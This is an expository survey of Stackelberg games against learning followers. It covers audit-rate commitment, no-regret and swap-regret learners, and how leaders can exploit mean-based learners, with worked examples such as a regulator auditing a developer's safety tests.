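# Stackelberg games with learning followers and revisable commitments

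## Leaders, followers and learning: the basic ideas

A Stackelberg game models two parties who act in turn. The leader announces a strategy, and the follower sees it and chooses a response. The model applies when one side can publicly commit to a strategy before the other acts, as when a tax office publishes its audit rate or a shop posts its prices. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the original case in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Market Structure and Equilibrium), in which one firm sets its output and a rival sees that figure before setting its own. The first firm gains from moving first because it can produce so much that the rival does best to produce less.

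Von Stackelberg's leader commits to a single quantity. For an inspector, it is more useful to commit to probabilities, so that the other side knows how often to expect a visit but not when. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analyzed a game in which one player has promised to perform a duty and an inspector, who can check only occasionally, may announce the probabilities of checking in advance. Regulators still face much the same problem. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can check only a fraction of the claims, and applicants decide what to report with that fraction in mind.

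The textbook solution of these games assumes that the leader knows how the follower will respond and that the leader cannot change its strategy after committing to it. This section starts with that solution because it is the benchmark for work that drops either assumption.

### Committing to an audit rate

When the leader takes action a and the follower takes action b, their payoffs are u_L(a, b) and u_F(a, b) respectively. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy x, which assigns probability x(a) to each action a. The expected payoffs are then u_L(x, b) and u_F(x, b). An action b is a best response to x if no other action gives the follower a higher expected payoff against x. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines the Stackelberg value V as the largest u_L(x, b) over all pairs (x, b) in which b is a best response to x. This definition breaks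 ties between best responses in the leader's favor.

A regulator requires an AI developer to run a safety test before each release. The developer either runs the test or skips it, and the regulator either audits the release or doesn't. If the developer runs the test, the regulator gets 0 without an audit and −1 with one. If the developer skips it, the regulator gets −10 without an audit and −5 with one. The developer gets 0 for testing, +1 for skipping the test without being audited and −3 for skipping it and being audited. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell lists the regulator's payoff first.

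| | Developer tests | Developer skips |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator audits | −1, 0 | −5, −3 |
| Regulator does not audit | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |

Suppose the regulator commits to auditing with probability p. Skipping then earns the developer (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p on average, and testing earns 0, so the developer skips if p is below one quarter and tests if p is above it. The regulator's payoff is −p if the developer tests and −10 + 5p if it skips. The regulator therefore wants the lowest audit rate that still makes testing a best response. That rate is one quarter, so the Stackelberg value is −0.25.

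If the two instead move simultaneously, no pair of definite actions is stable. If the developer tests, the regulator prefers not to audit; if the regulator doesn't audit, the developer prefers to skip testing; if the developer skips, the regulator prefers to audit; and if the regulator audits, the developer prefers to test. The only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own) has both sides randomizing. Let q be the probability that the developer skips. Auditing earns the regulator −(1 − q) − 5q = −1 − 4q, and not auditing earns −10q. The regulator is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which happens at q = 1/6. Its payoff is then −10/6, or about −1.67.

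The regulator audits a quarter of the time in both versions, but commitment changes how often the developer tests. In the simultaneous game, the developer must skip testing one time in six, or the regulator would have no reason to audit. A regulator committed to its audit rate audits even without that reason, so the developer can test every time. The developer earns 0 in both versions, so the regulator gets the whole gain of about 1.42 per release.

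Part of that gain comes from commitment itself and part from randomizing. A regulator that could commit only to a definite action would audit every release and earn −1, which is better than the −1.67 it earns without commitment. Randomizing adds another 0.75. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a similar example in which the leader earns 2 from simultaneous play and 3.5 from committing to an even mixture. The paper concludes that a leader confined to deterministic strategies captures none of the gain. That conclusion is too strong even for this example, because if the leader commits to its second action with certainty, the follower switches and the leader earns 3.

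### Why commitment does not hurt, and how to compute it

In any two-player game, a leader that can commit to a mixed strategy earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose the leader commits to its strategy x from a Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is a best response to x, and the leader's equilibrium payoff is an average of its payoffs against those actions. At least one of them gives the leader no less than this average, so a follower that breaks ties in the leader's favor gives the leader at least its equilibrium payoff. The leader may earn even more by committing to a different strategy.

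von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a more general version. It covers games with ties, by comparing whole sets of equilibrium payoffs, and it extends the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. They also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The result depends, too, on the follower seeing the commitment. A regulator whose audit rate nobody can observe is back in the simultaneous game.

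To find the best commitment, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that it is enough to solve one linear program for each follower action. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and computers solve even large ones quickly. For a given follower action b, the program is:

- maximize Σ x(a) u_L(a, b), summing over the leader's actions a,
- subject to Σ x(a) u_F(a, b) ≥ Σ x(a) u_F(a, b′) for every other follower action b′,
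- with all x(a) ≥ 0 and Σ x(a) = 1.

Each program finds the leader's best strategy among those that make b a best response, and the leader chooses the best of these strategies. If no strategy makes b a best response, the program has no solution. The audit game needs two programs. For "test", the regulator maximizes −p subject to 1 − 4p ≤ 0, which gives p = 1/4 and a payoff of −0.25. For "skip", it maximizes −10 + 5p subject to 1 − 4p ≥ 0, which also gives p = 1/4 but a payoff of −8.75. *Audit Games* (2013) applies the same method to an auditor with many targets, with one optimization problem for each target an adversary might attack.

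Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011) merged the separate programs into one. Its variables are the probabilities of pairs (a, b). The leader draws a pair, plays a and recommends b to the follower, and the constraints ensure that the follower never gains by disobeying. A correlated equilibrium must also satisfy matching constraints for the leader. Since removing constraints cannot lower a maximum, the leader does at least as well by committing, and von Stengel and Zamir's result follows. The recommendations cannot raise the leader's payoff above V, because after each one the follower is best responding to some mixed strategy, which gives the leader at most V on average. These results are for a single follower; with two, the optimal commitment is already hard to compute, as Das and colleagues note.

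The two programs above both give p = 1/4, but the regulator's payoff differs by 8.5 between them. At that rate the developer is indifferent, so the regulator's payoff depends on how the developer breaks the tie. If it skips, the regulator has to audit slightly more often. A rate of 26 percent earns −0.26 and 25.1 percent earns −0.251, but no rate is best, because for every rate above one quarter there is a slightly lower one, still above one quarter, that earns more. Das and colleagues, who assume that ties always go against the auditor, prove that an exact optimum may fail to exist in their model and compute near-optimal policies instead. In their example, the threshold is also one quarter, and the auditor earns nearly 1.875 per applicant just above that rate and 0.25 exactly on it.

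### Followers that learn

A follower can best respond to an announcement only if it believes the announcement and knows what each action would earn. Many followers instead act, see what happens and adjust. Suppose that the two sides play the same game for T rounds, that the leader takes actions a₁, …, a_T and the follower b₁, …, b_T, and that each adds up its payoffs. The follower's regret is

max over b of Σ u_F(a_t, b) − Σ u_F(a_t, b_t),

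the amount by which the best single action, played throughout, would have beaten what the follower did. The comparison holds the leader's moves fixed, although a real leader might have moved differently had the follower done so. A follower is a no-regret learner if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the leader does.

The no-regret assumption is weaker than full rationality and more realistic for some markets. Braverman, Mao and colleagues adopted it for search advertising bidders in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), partly because earlier work on Bing auction data had found most bidders' behaviour consistent with it.

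A no-regret learner has to randomize. If a developer chooses by a fixed rule that the regulator can predict, the regulator can audit exactly when the developer is about to skip testing. A developer that skips in a fraction s of the rounds then earns −3s per round. Always testing would have earned 0, and always skipping would have earned −3s + (1 − s), so the developer's regret per round is the larger of 3s and 1 − s, which is never below 0.75. Auditing this way may not serve the regulator's own interest, but a no-regret guarantee has to hold whatever the leader does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves in general that every deterministic learner fails in this way.

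The standard randomized rule is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. Let U_b be the total payoff that action b would have earned so far. The follower plays b with probability

c^(U_b) / Σ c^(U_b′),

where the sum runs over all its actions and the number c, greater than 1, sets the speed of learning. In Hartline's notation c is (1 + ε)^(1/h), where h is the width of the range of payoffs and ε is the learning rate.

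With c = 2, the weight of skipping doubles after each unaudited round and falls to an eighth after each audited one. The weight of testing stays at 1, because testing always pays 0. Here are a few rounds in which the regulator audits every fourth release:

| Round | Total payoff of skipping so far | Weights, test : skip | Probability of skipping | Audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | no |
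| 2 | 1 | 1 : 2 | 0.67 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 : 4 | 0.80 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 1 : 8 | 0.89 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | |

Over the first four rounds the developer expects to earn 0.50 + 0.67 + 0.80 − 2.67, or −0.70. Playing either action throughout would have earned 0, so its total regret is 0.70. Learning this fast is convenient for a table, but it changes the developer's choices too abruptly to be no-regret. For k actions, n rounds and payoffs that span a range h, Hartline shows that a learning rate of ε = √(ln k / n) keeps expected regret per round to at most 2h√(ln k / n). The developer has two actions and a payoff range of 4, so the bound is about 0.67 for 100 rounds and 0.067 for 10,000.

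In the table, the regulator audits at the Stackelberg rate, which leaves the developer indifferent between testing and skipping. The developer returns to even odds every four rounds and never settles on testing. A smaller c would shrink the swings and leave it skipping about half the time. A learner has no reason to break the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader must make the desired response strictly better. If the regulator audits 30 percent of releases, skipping loses 0.2 per round on average, the developer's weight on skipping shrinks, and the regulator's payoff settles near −0.30. Deng and colleagues make the same adjustment for games in general. They assume that the follower has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. Some leader strategy then makes the desired response strictly best, and the leader mixes a little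 of it into the Stackelberg strategy. In the audit game, auditing every release is such a strategy.

Exponential weights requires the follower to know what each action would have earned. A developer that always learns whether the auditor came knows this, even in rounds when it tested. A follower that sees only the payoff of the action it took can use a variant called EXP3. EXP3 tries every action now and then, and scales up the payoffs of rarely played actions to compensate. It is also no-regret, but it learns more slowly.

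Both rules belong to the class of mean-based learners, which Braverman and colleagues introduced. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, σ_b is the total that action b would have earned up to the current round. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays b with probability at most γ whenever σ_b is more than γT below the total of some other action. It is mean-based if this holds for a γ that shrinks to zero as T grows. For example, with γ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the developer must skip with probability at most 0.1 once skipping has fallen more than 400 points behind testing in the audit game's original units. Exponential weights, tuned for 1,000 rounds, meets that condition. A mean-based learner is not necessarily no-regret. A follower that always takes the action with the best past total is mean-based, but because it is deterministic, a hostile leader can keep its average regret per round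 from shrinking to zero.

Mean-based learners weigh early rounds as heavily as recent ones. An action that did well for a long time therefore keeps the highest average payoff for a while after it has become a poor choice, and in some games a leader can gain from this delay by changing its strategy.

A stricter measure, swap regret, picks up this kind of error. It allows a separate correction for each action the follower played:

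max over π of Σ [u_F(a_t, π(b_t)) − u_F(a_t, b_t)],

where π is any rule that assigns a substitute to each action. Blum and Mansour, in a textbook chapter, illustrate such a correction with an investor who hears that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Suppose that the investor holds IBM for two years and gold for the next two, and earns 1 each year. Microsoft earned 2 a year in the first two years and lost 2 a year afterwards. IBM earned nothing in the later years, and gold nothing in the earlier ones. No single asset held throughout would have earned more than 2, against the investor's 4, so the investor has no regret in the ordinary sense. Replacing IBM with Microsoft in the IBM years would have raised the total to 6, so the swap regret is 2.

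A no-swap-regret learner is one whose average swap regret goes to zero whatever the leader does. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to build one from any no-regret algorithm. The follower runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action and sets its probabilities so that it uses the copy for action b with the same probability as it plays b. Each copy's regret then covers the rounds assigned to its own action, so with k actions the total swap regret is at most k times the regret of a single copy.

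Deng and colleagues show that every no-regret learner with only two actions is also a no-swap-regret learner. Their argument, applied to the audit game, is that the developer can replace its skips with tests, its tests with skips, or both at once, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains. If neither of those gains grows in proportion to T, their sum doesn't either. The two kinds of learner can differ in this game only if the developer has a third option, such as a partial test.

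### What the textbook solution takes for granted

The regulator's calculation required it to know the developer's payoffs. If the developer gains g from an unaudited skip and loses f from an audited one, the threshold audit rate is g/(g + f). If g is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 25 to 40 percent. If the regulator still audits a quarter of releases, the developer always skips and the regulator's payoff is −8.75. The regulator could find the threshold by trying different rates, but the developer would skip some tests in the process. If the developer is itself learning, its reaction to a new rate also depends on what happened under the old ones.

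The second assumption was that the regulator carries out what it announced. Once the developer has tested, an audit no longer benefits the regulator, which would save 0.25 per release on average by quietly cancelling the programme. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out. A regulator may also change course for less cynical reasons, such as learning something new or a change in the law. A revision is any change that a leader makes to its commitment after the follower has begun to respond, whatever the motive.

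Evidence about what happens without these assumptions comes from several sources, and none can replace the others. A theorem holds for every game and learner that meets its definitions, often only as the number of rounds grows very large, but it doesn't establish whether any actual regulator or company meets them. Simulations show what particular algorithms do in a finite time, with payoffs that the programmer chose. In experiments with people, researchers can vary the leader's commitment and observe the response, though usually for small stakes. Historical cases involve the actual parties and stakes, but we can't observe what would have happened without the revision, so it is hard to separate its effect from the effect of whatever prompted it.

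## Theorems: what a leader gains by changing its strategy against a learner

A regulator that faces a learning developer can audit at the same rate for years, or it can audit heavily at first and relax later. In this section, the developer ignores announcements and reacts only to the regulator's past actions. The regulator is the leader, and it knows both sides' payoffs and that the developer, the follower, is a no-regret learner. The leader can always get close to the Stackelberg value V by playing one fixed strategy. The question is when it can earn more by changing its strategy over time.

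### What a fixed strategy earns

Deng and colleagues proved the guarantee for fixed strategies. Let x be the leader's Stackelberg strategy and b the response that gives the leader V. To break possible ties, the leader mixes in a little of a second strategy x′, against which b beats every other action by at least some κ > 0. In every round it plays

x* = (1 − δ)x + δx′,

where δ is small. Against x*, b beats every other action by at least δκ, so the follower adds at least δκ to its expected regret each time it plays something else. If its regret over T rounds is at most R, it can do so at most R/(δκ) times. Since R grows more slowly than T, the share of such rounds goes to zero. In all other rounds the leader averages V − δ(V − u_L(x′, b)), which approaches V as δ shrinks.

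A suitable x′ exists as long as b is not weakly dominated. Suppose that against every leader strategy, some other action did at least as well as b. Then, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of the other actions would do at least as well as b against every leader strategy, so b would be weakly dominated.

The guarantee can fail without this assumption. Suppose the developer in the audit game has a third option, a sham test that always gives it the same payoff as a real test but gives the regulator −10. V is still −0.25, because the definition breaks ties in the regulator's favor. But a no-regret developer can run the sham test whenever it would have run the real one, and no audit rate makes the real test better for it.

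The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and 10,000 rounds can be too few for the leader to gain much. In the original audit game, x′ is to audit every release, κ is 3, and δ = 1/15 gives an audit rate of 30 percent. At that rate, a developer loses 0.2 points each time it skips a test. The regret bound for exponential weights is about 670 points over 10,000 rounds, which allows up to 3,300 skipped tests. A developer that uses exponential weights tuned for 10,000 rounds would skip about 1,600. The regulator would then average about −1.64 per release, hardly better than the −1.67 it gets in the simultaneous game. It would do better over those 10,000 rounds by auditing half of all releases. Each skipped test would then lose the developer 1 point, so it would skip only about 330, and the regulator would average about −0.73.

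### When changing strategy does not help

Deng and colleagues also found three conditions under which the leader cannot average more than V in the long run, even if it adapts its play to everything the follower does.

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same number. Let x̄ be the leader's average strategy over all T rounds. A no-regret follower earns at least what its best single action would have earned against x̄, minus its regret. Because the payoffs have a constant sum, the leader earns at most what x̄ would earn against a best response, plus that regret. No strategy earns more than V against a best response. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) notes that the leader's total gain over V is therefore no larger than the follower's regret bound.

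This argument does not cover the audit game, where both sides lose when an audit catches a skipped test. In such games, the follower's low regret does not directly limit what the leader earns.

Low swap regret limits the leader's gain. For each follower action b, let x_b be the leader's average strategy in the rounds when the follower played b. If b is a best response to x_b, the leader averaged at most V in those rounds, by the definition of V. If it is not, the follower would have gained by playing a better action in all of those rounds. For a no-swap-regret learner, this possible gain, averaged over all rounds of the game, tends to zero, so such rounds must be rare or the mistake in them must be small.

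The proof by Deng and colleagues treats the smallest possible gain from a replacement as a constant, although it depends on the leader's play and could shrink as T grows. Hartline's version closes this gap by loosening the constraints of the linear program that finds the leader's best strategy for inducing b, so that b need only be within r of a best response. The leader's optimum is then at most V + Cr, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Averaging this bound over the follower's actions shows that a leader facing a learner with average swap regret r earns at most V + Cr per round. In the audit game C is one quarter, because a developer that tolerates a loss of r will still test at an audit rate of (1 − r)/4, which saves the regulator r/4.

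The remaining condition is that the follower has only two actions. Every no-regret learner is then also a no-swap-regret learner, so the same limit applies.

In the audit game, suppose that the regulator audits half of all releases for m rounds and then stops auditing for m rounds. During the first phase, skipping would have earned the developer an average of −1 per round, so the total for skipping falls to −m while the total for testing stays at 0, and the developer learns to test. When the audits stop, the total for skipping rises by 1 per round and takes m rounds to get back to 0, so a developer that goes by these totals keeps testing for the whole pause.

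The regulator's payoff is −0.5 per round in the first phase and 0 in the second. This averages to −0.25, the same as under the Stackelberg strategy, so the m rounds of testing without audits give it no net gain. Auditing every release for m rounds and then pausing for 3m rounds gives the same average. After n rounds with k audits, the total for skipping is n − 4k, and the developer keeps testing only while this is below zero. The regulator can choose when to audit, but to keep the developer testing it must audit at least one in every four releases. If it extends the second phase from m to 1.2m rounds, the developer skips in the last 0.2m and the regulator's average payoff falls to about −1.14.

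These figures assume the developer switches abruptly when the totals cross. A developer using exponential weights skips some tests early in the first phase and again near the end of the pause. Over 10,000 rounds, with m = 5,000, the regulator would average about −0.82, which is worse than the −0.73 it would get by auditing half of all releases throughout.

### Beating the Stackelberg value with three actions

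When the follower has three actions, a leader can gain a great deal by changing its strategy. Deng and colleagues constructed the following game to show this. The leader chooses Up or Down. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and 0.1 stands in for a small parameter.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader earns something only when it plays Down and the follower plays Right. A follower that knew the leader was playing Down would choose Mid instead.

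No fixed strategy earns the leader more than 0. If the leader plays Up with probability p, the follower expects 1.1p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Mid and 0 from Right. For p below one half, Mid is best and the leader gets −2. For p between one half and 10/11, Right is best and the leader gets 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. For p above 10/11, Left is best and the leader gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

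Now let the leader play Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500 rounds, against a follower that always takes the action with the highest total so far. The totals develop as follows, with ties going the leader's way:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Follower's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The follower plays Left for the first 550 rounds, and the leader earns nothing. From round 551 to round 1,000, the follower plays Right while the leader plays Down, so the leader earns 2 per round. Its total is 900, an average of 0.9 over the 1,000 rounds. In the original theorem, the small parameter shrinks as the number of rounds grows, which brings the leader's average close to 1.

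The follower has no regret at the end. It earned 50 in the first 500 rounds, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds and got 0 after that, for a total of 0. Playing only Left would have earned −450, and playing only Mid or only Right would have earned 0. But its swap regret is 450, because replacing Right with Mid would have raised its payoff by 1 in each of the last 450 rounds. The follower misses this because its total for Mid still includes the 500 rounds of Up, when Mid did badly.

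A true no-regret learner such as exponential weights switches more gradually, so the leader loses most of the gain in a short game. Against exponential weights tuned for 1,000 rounds, the same schedule earns the leader about 0.26 per round, mainly because the follower is slow to shift to Left when Left is slightly better than Right. With a million rounds and a schedule a thousand times longer, the leader earns about 0.87 per round.

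The leader also has to know when the game ends. If it keeps playing Down after round 1,000, Mid pulls ahead and the leader loses 2 per round. Starting over doesn't help either, because Left is by then 450 points behind Right and gains only 0.1 on it in each round of Up. Catching up would take 4,500 rounds, and the leader would lose 2 in each of them. Other games may call for more complicated schedules, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that finding a nearly optimal one is computationally hard in general.

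A no-swap-regret learner avoids the trap because, as Hartline explains, it keeps separate records for each action it takes. In Blum and Mansour's construction, the copy of the algorithm assigned to Right gives weight only to the rounds in which the follower plays Right. Almost all of those rounds come after the leader has switched to Down, when Mid earns 1 and Right earns 0, so the copy soon recommends Mid. If the game is long enough for the copy to learn, the leader loses 2 per round for most of the second half, and the schedule that earned 0.9 per round loses about 0.9 instead.

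### Swap regret as the dividing line

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that a learning follower must minimize swap regret to be safe in every game. If a learning algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the whole sequence.

The proof constructs the game from the learner's own mistakes. Let π be the replacement rule that would have gained the follower R. The leader has one action for each round of the bad sequence, and by playing them in order it reproduces that sequence. The leader's payoff is half of what the follower would gain by following π:

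u_L(a, b) = ½ [u_F(a, π(b)) − u_F(a, b)].

The sequence therefore earns the leader R/2. If the leader plays a fixed strategy, a best-responding follower cannot gain by applying π, so the leader earns at most 0. In the three-action game, π replaces Right with Mid and leaves the other actions unchanged. The formula gives the leader −½ for Up against Right, +½ for Down against Right and 0 elsewhere. The 1,000-round schedule then earns the leader 225, half of the swap regret of 450. The Right column of the table above has these payoffs multiplied by four.

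A leader can exploit a learner with high swap regret only if the leader's payoffs reward the learner's particular mistakes, as they do by design in this construction. The result therefore does not imply that such a learner is exploitable in every game. A regulator with different interests may gain nothing from the same developer's errors.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) calculates the most a leader could earn against any no-regret learner for a particular game. Another linear program maximizes the leader's average payoff over all joint distributions of the two players' actions that leave the follower without regret. In the three-action game, the maximum is 22/21, or about 1.05 per round. At this optimum, the follower plays Left whenever the leader plays Up and Right whenever the leader plays Down, and the leader plays Down 11 times in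 21. If the leader played Down more often, the follower would regret not having always played Mid.

The leader can reach this limit against an unusual learner that follows a prearranged schedule as long as the leader does, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the leader deviates. Brown and colleagues also show that in some games no leader can reach the limit against mean-based learners. The limit is therefore more useful for ruling out large gains than for predicting what a leader would earn against a real follower.

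Ordinary swap regret is also the wrong measure when the follower has private information or makes several moves in sequence. Suppose that each release is either easy or hard to test, and only the developer knows which. The developer could run one no-swap-regret algorithm for easy releases and another for hard ones, but Mansour and colleagues give an example in which a leader can still exploit a follower that does this. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) define a measure that works for these games, called profile swap regret. The average of the two players' joint play can be written as a mixture of strategy pairs, and profile swap regret is the smallest average amount, over all such mixtures, by which the follower falls short of best responding to the leader. If it is zero, the leader's payoff is an average of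 payoffs that are each at most V. They prove that a learner is safe from manipulation in these games exactly when its average profile swap regret goes to zero, and they give efficient algorithms that achieve this.

These results all apply to a single follower, but a regulator usually has several. D'Andrea (2022) shows in *Playing Against No-Regret Players* that with two followers even the guarantee for fixed strategies fails. In one example, the followers want to coordinate and can do so in two ways, which give the leader 1 and 0. If they settle on the second, neither has any regret and the leader gets 0, although its Stackelberg value is 1. That value assumes the followers coordinate in the leader's favor, but the guarantee can fail even without this assumption. In another example, the Stackelberg value is 0 even if the followers choose the equilibrium that is worst for the leader, yet two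 no-regret followers hold the leader to −1/3 by cycling through three pairs of actions.

Swap regret's protection can also fail when there are two followers. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two followers each try to match the leader's choice of 0 or 1, and the leader earns 1 whenever the followers disagree. Both followers use Blum and Mansour's algorithm. If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, both followers stay close to even odds and disagree about half the time. If it instead chooses at random with fixed odds, one number gets ahead by chance, both followers lean toward it, and they disagree less often. The leader thus gains by varying its play in a fixed pattern, even though each follower has only two actions and vanishing swap regret. The proven gain is small, but it does not shrink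 as the game gets longer. Collina and colleagues also construct learning rules that remove the gain if all the followers adopt them, but these rules require computing a Nash equilibrium in every round.

### How slowly the protection can take hold

Even for a single follower, the bound V + Cr protects the follower only once r is small compared with 1/C. Hartline gives an example in which C can be as large as one likes:

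| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. A follower that best responds plays Right whenever the leader might play Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But if the follower tolerates a loss of r, with r at most ε, the leader can play Up with probability r/ε and still have the follower play Left. So C is 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

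The leader can benefit even by playing the same action in every round. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that the follower uses exponential weights and has set its learning rate for payoffs that range over one point. Exponential weights has no swap regret here because the follower has two actions. If the leader always plays Up, the follower still plays Left about 40 percent of the time over 10,000 rounds, so the leader averages 0.40. Over a million rounds, the leader still averages about 0.08.

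The follower is slow because its learning rate is too low for the small payoff difference it has to detect, not because Left is weakly dominated. If the follower lost a ten-thousandth of a point by playing Right against Down, Left would no longer be dominated and the Stackelberg value would rise only to about 0.01, but the leader would still earn just as much by always playing Up. A follower that knew its payoffs never exceeded 0.01 could set a rate 100 times higher, and the leader's average payoff over 10,000 rounds would then fall to about 0.01.

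## Theorems: changing contracts and messages, and the difficulty of planning

In the games so far, the leader chooses from a short list of actions. Many leaders instead set the terms of a contract, as an employer does, or decide what to tell the follower, as an adviser does. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) covers all of these cases in one model, in which the leader never commits.

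### How close a leader gets to the Stackelberg value

Each round of Lin and Chen's model has three steps:

1. The follower uses what it has learned to choose a rule, which assigns an action or a mixture of actions to each message it might receive.
2. The leader, which may know this rule, chooses how often to send each message and which decision (a pay rate, for example) goes with it.
3. The follower receives a message and acts by its rule. Both sides collect their payoffs, and the follower learns from the result.

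Regret now compares the follower's play with the best fixed rule, and swap regret allows a separate correction for each message-action pair. A follower can keep either low by running a separate learning algorithm for each message.

The leader moves after the follower in every round, which looks like an advantage. But if it exploits the follower's rule in one round, the follower may learn a rule that suits the leader less. For ordinary Stackelberg games, Lin and Chen calculate how far the leader can end up from the Stackelberg value V. Suppose that the leader's payoffs lie between −B and B, and that for every follower action some leader strategy makes that action at least G better than any other. Then:

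- against a follower with average regret r, the leader can earn at least V − 4B√(r/G) per round with a fixed strategy;
- against a follower with average swap regret s, the leader earns at most V + 2Bs/G per round, even if it knows the algorithm and keeps changing its strategy.

If B and G are both 1 and r and s are both 0.01, the floor is 0.4 below V and the ceiling is 0.02 above it. A follower with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1 needs about 110,000 rounds of exponential weights before its regret bound falls to 0.01 per round. That bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so the leader's possible shortfall is inversely proportional to the fourth root. Cutting the shortfall from 0.4 to 0.04 therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

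The audit game shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that the developer's average regret is 0.01 and that the regulator audits at a rate of 1/4 + d. Each skipped test lowers the developer's payoff by 4d, so the developer can skip tests in at most a fraction 0.01/(4d) of the rounds. A larger d requires more audits, which lower the regulator's payoff, while a smaller d permits more skipped tests, each of which lowers it by about 8 points. The best compromise is to audit about 40 percent of releases. The developer can then skip 1.7 percent of its tests, and the regulator is guaranteed a payoff of at least −0.53, which is 0.28 below V. The regulator faces no such compromise when the developer's mistakes are in its favor. By the bound in the previous section, an average swap regret of 0.01 gains the regulator at most 0.0025.

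In general, a follower with average regret r can make mistakes of size √r in a fraction √r of the rounds, and a mistake that barely lowers the follower's payoff may lower the leader's a lot. Lin and Chen prove that in some games, whatever the leader does, there is a no-swap-regret learner that keeps the leader's payoff below V by an amount on the order of √r.

Their example is a persuasion problem. Thirty percent of products are good, and an adviser, who knows which ones, earns 1 whenever the client buys. The client gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one. If the adviser could commit, it would recommend every good product and three in seven of the bad ones. Half of its recommendations would then be good, which is just enough for the client to follow them, and the adviser would earn 0.6 per round. In a single round without commitment, the adviser earns nothing because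 the client knows it would recommend every product.

A learning client responds to the adviser's record, so an adviser that keeps to one policy can approach 0.6 without commitment. Its recommendations must be somewhat more reliable than the commitment solution requires, for the same reason that the regulator has to audit more often. If the client's average regret is 0.01, the adviser can guarantee itself only about 0.46.

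Against a mean-based follower, the leader can also gain by changing what its messages mean. In a slightly altered version of Lin and Chen's example, the follower has the same payoffs as in the previous section's three-action game, but chance picks Up or Down with equal odds and only the leader sees the result. The leader earns 2 if the follower plays Right in Down, loses 2 if it plays Right in Up, and gets 0 otherwise. No fixed way of sending messages earns the leader more than 0. Instead, it sends message 1 in Up and message 2 in Down for the first 500 rounds, then swaps them for the next 500. In the second half, it sends message 1, which now always means Down, about 250 times. As in the original game, the follower is slow to switch to Mid. It answers message 1 with Left about 25 times and then with Right, which earns the leader 450, or 0.45 per round over the whole game. The follower keeps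 answering message 2 with Mid, which earns the leader 0.

### Paying first and then not at all

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, found the leader's best schedule for a common kind of contract. An employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so it pays the worker a share of the value of each success. In their example, a success is worth 1:

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
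|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The worker makes no effort if its share is below one third, a medium effort if the share is between one third and two thirds, and a high effort above that. An employer that offers the same share every round does best at either threshold, where it earns 1/3 per round if the worker breaks ties in the employer's favor.

Now let the employer offer two thirds for 600 rounds and nothing for the next 600, to a worker that always chooses the effort with the highest total so far:

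| After round | None | Medium | High | Worker's next effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Medium |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | |

In the second half, the worker makes a medium effort for no pay and the employer keeps all the output, 1/2 per round. The employer's total is 500, compared with 400 under the best fixed share. The worker gains 100 in the first half and loses it all in the second.

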